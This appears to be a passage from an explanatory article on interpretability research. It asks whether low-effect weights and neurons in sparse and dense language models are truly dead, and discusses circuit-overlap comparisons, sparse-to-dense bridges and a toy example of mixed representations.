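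Such small effects can add up, as with the flat directions that store memorised text. Removing a million weights like the one above would raise the loss by 0.5 if their effects added. A weight whose measured effect is at the noise floor therefore has little average effect on the tested text when removed alone, but it is not necessarily dead.

Some of the nonzero weights in sparse models may still be dead. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86 nonzero input weights, and 66 of these weights had effects below the noise floor on a sample of 5,000 sequences. Sparse training mostly selects weights by size, which doesn't guarantee that they are useful. Removing all 66 together and testing the model on varied text, including rare cases, would be a much better test of whether they are dead than removing them one at a time.

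Some whole neurons may also be idle. Gao and colleagues report that their training method produces many dead neurons. To reduce the number, they made each neuron keep at least four nonzero weights, but they suspect this also preserves some irrelevant neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights. In the widest model with the strictest limit, 22.9% of the neurons were active on fewer than one token in a million. The weights attached to such neurons are good candidates for dead weight, though a few might matter on very rare text.

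### Whether dense models work the same way

A model trained under such a strict limit may organise itself differently from an ordinary one, but Gao and colleagues found some similarities in behaviour. Sparse and dense models tended to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. The sparse model's bracket circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should weaken the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error in the sparse model, and also in dense models of similar ability.

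The researchers then trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. This shows that the bridge can connect related information in the two models, but not that models trained separately would develop the same circuits, because training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one.

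*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from separate dense and 75% sparse models that predicted the next step in short logical proofs. Sheng and Fu grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, then measured the overlap between the ten highest-scoring groups. The mean overlap (intersection over union) was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by score.

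This could mean that the models are organised differently, but the measure is not very informative. Repeated searches on a single model gave an IoU of 0.78 to 0.80, while the random baseline for the sparse model was 0.75 to 0.77. The overlap between the top attention heads was even less reliable. It fell from 0.666 to about 0.03 when the researchers broke ties between heads at random instead of in numerical order. In one pair of examples they examined closely, both models followed the same broad steps but used different components.

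### Why the other weights in a dense model may still be needed

Even if sparse and dense models used the same method, a good sparse model wouldn't show that most of a dense model's weights are idle. The sparse model is a separate network with its own weights, and it may need more neurons to reach the same loss.

Suppose a network with two hidden units receives two numbers, a and b, and must output them unchanged. A sparse version needs only four nonzero weights, because one hidden unit carries a and the other carries b. In a dense version, the hidden units carry a + b and a − b, like the two neurons in the example from Saha and colleagues, and the output layer takes half their sum and half their difference to recover a and b.

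Four weights are enough for the task, but all eight weights in the dense version are nonzero, and deleting any one of them changes at least one output. For example, deleting the weight from b to the first hidden unit changes the outputs to a − b/2 and b/2.

Korznikov and colleagues found similar mixing in a small language model trained on children's stories. At each token, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active. They trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Few of those roles are likely to matter at any one token, so a dense neuron can seem unimportant on a narrow test even if the model needs it for other text.
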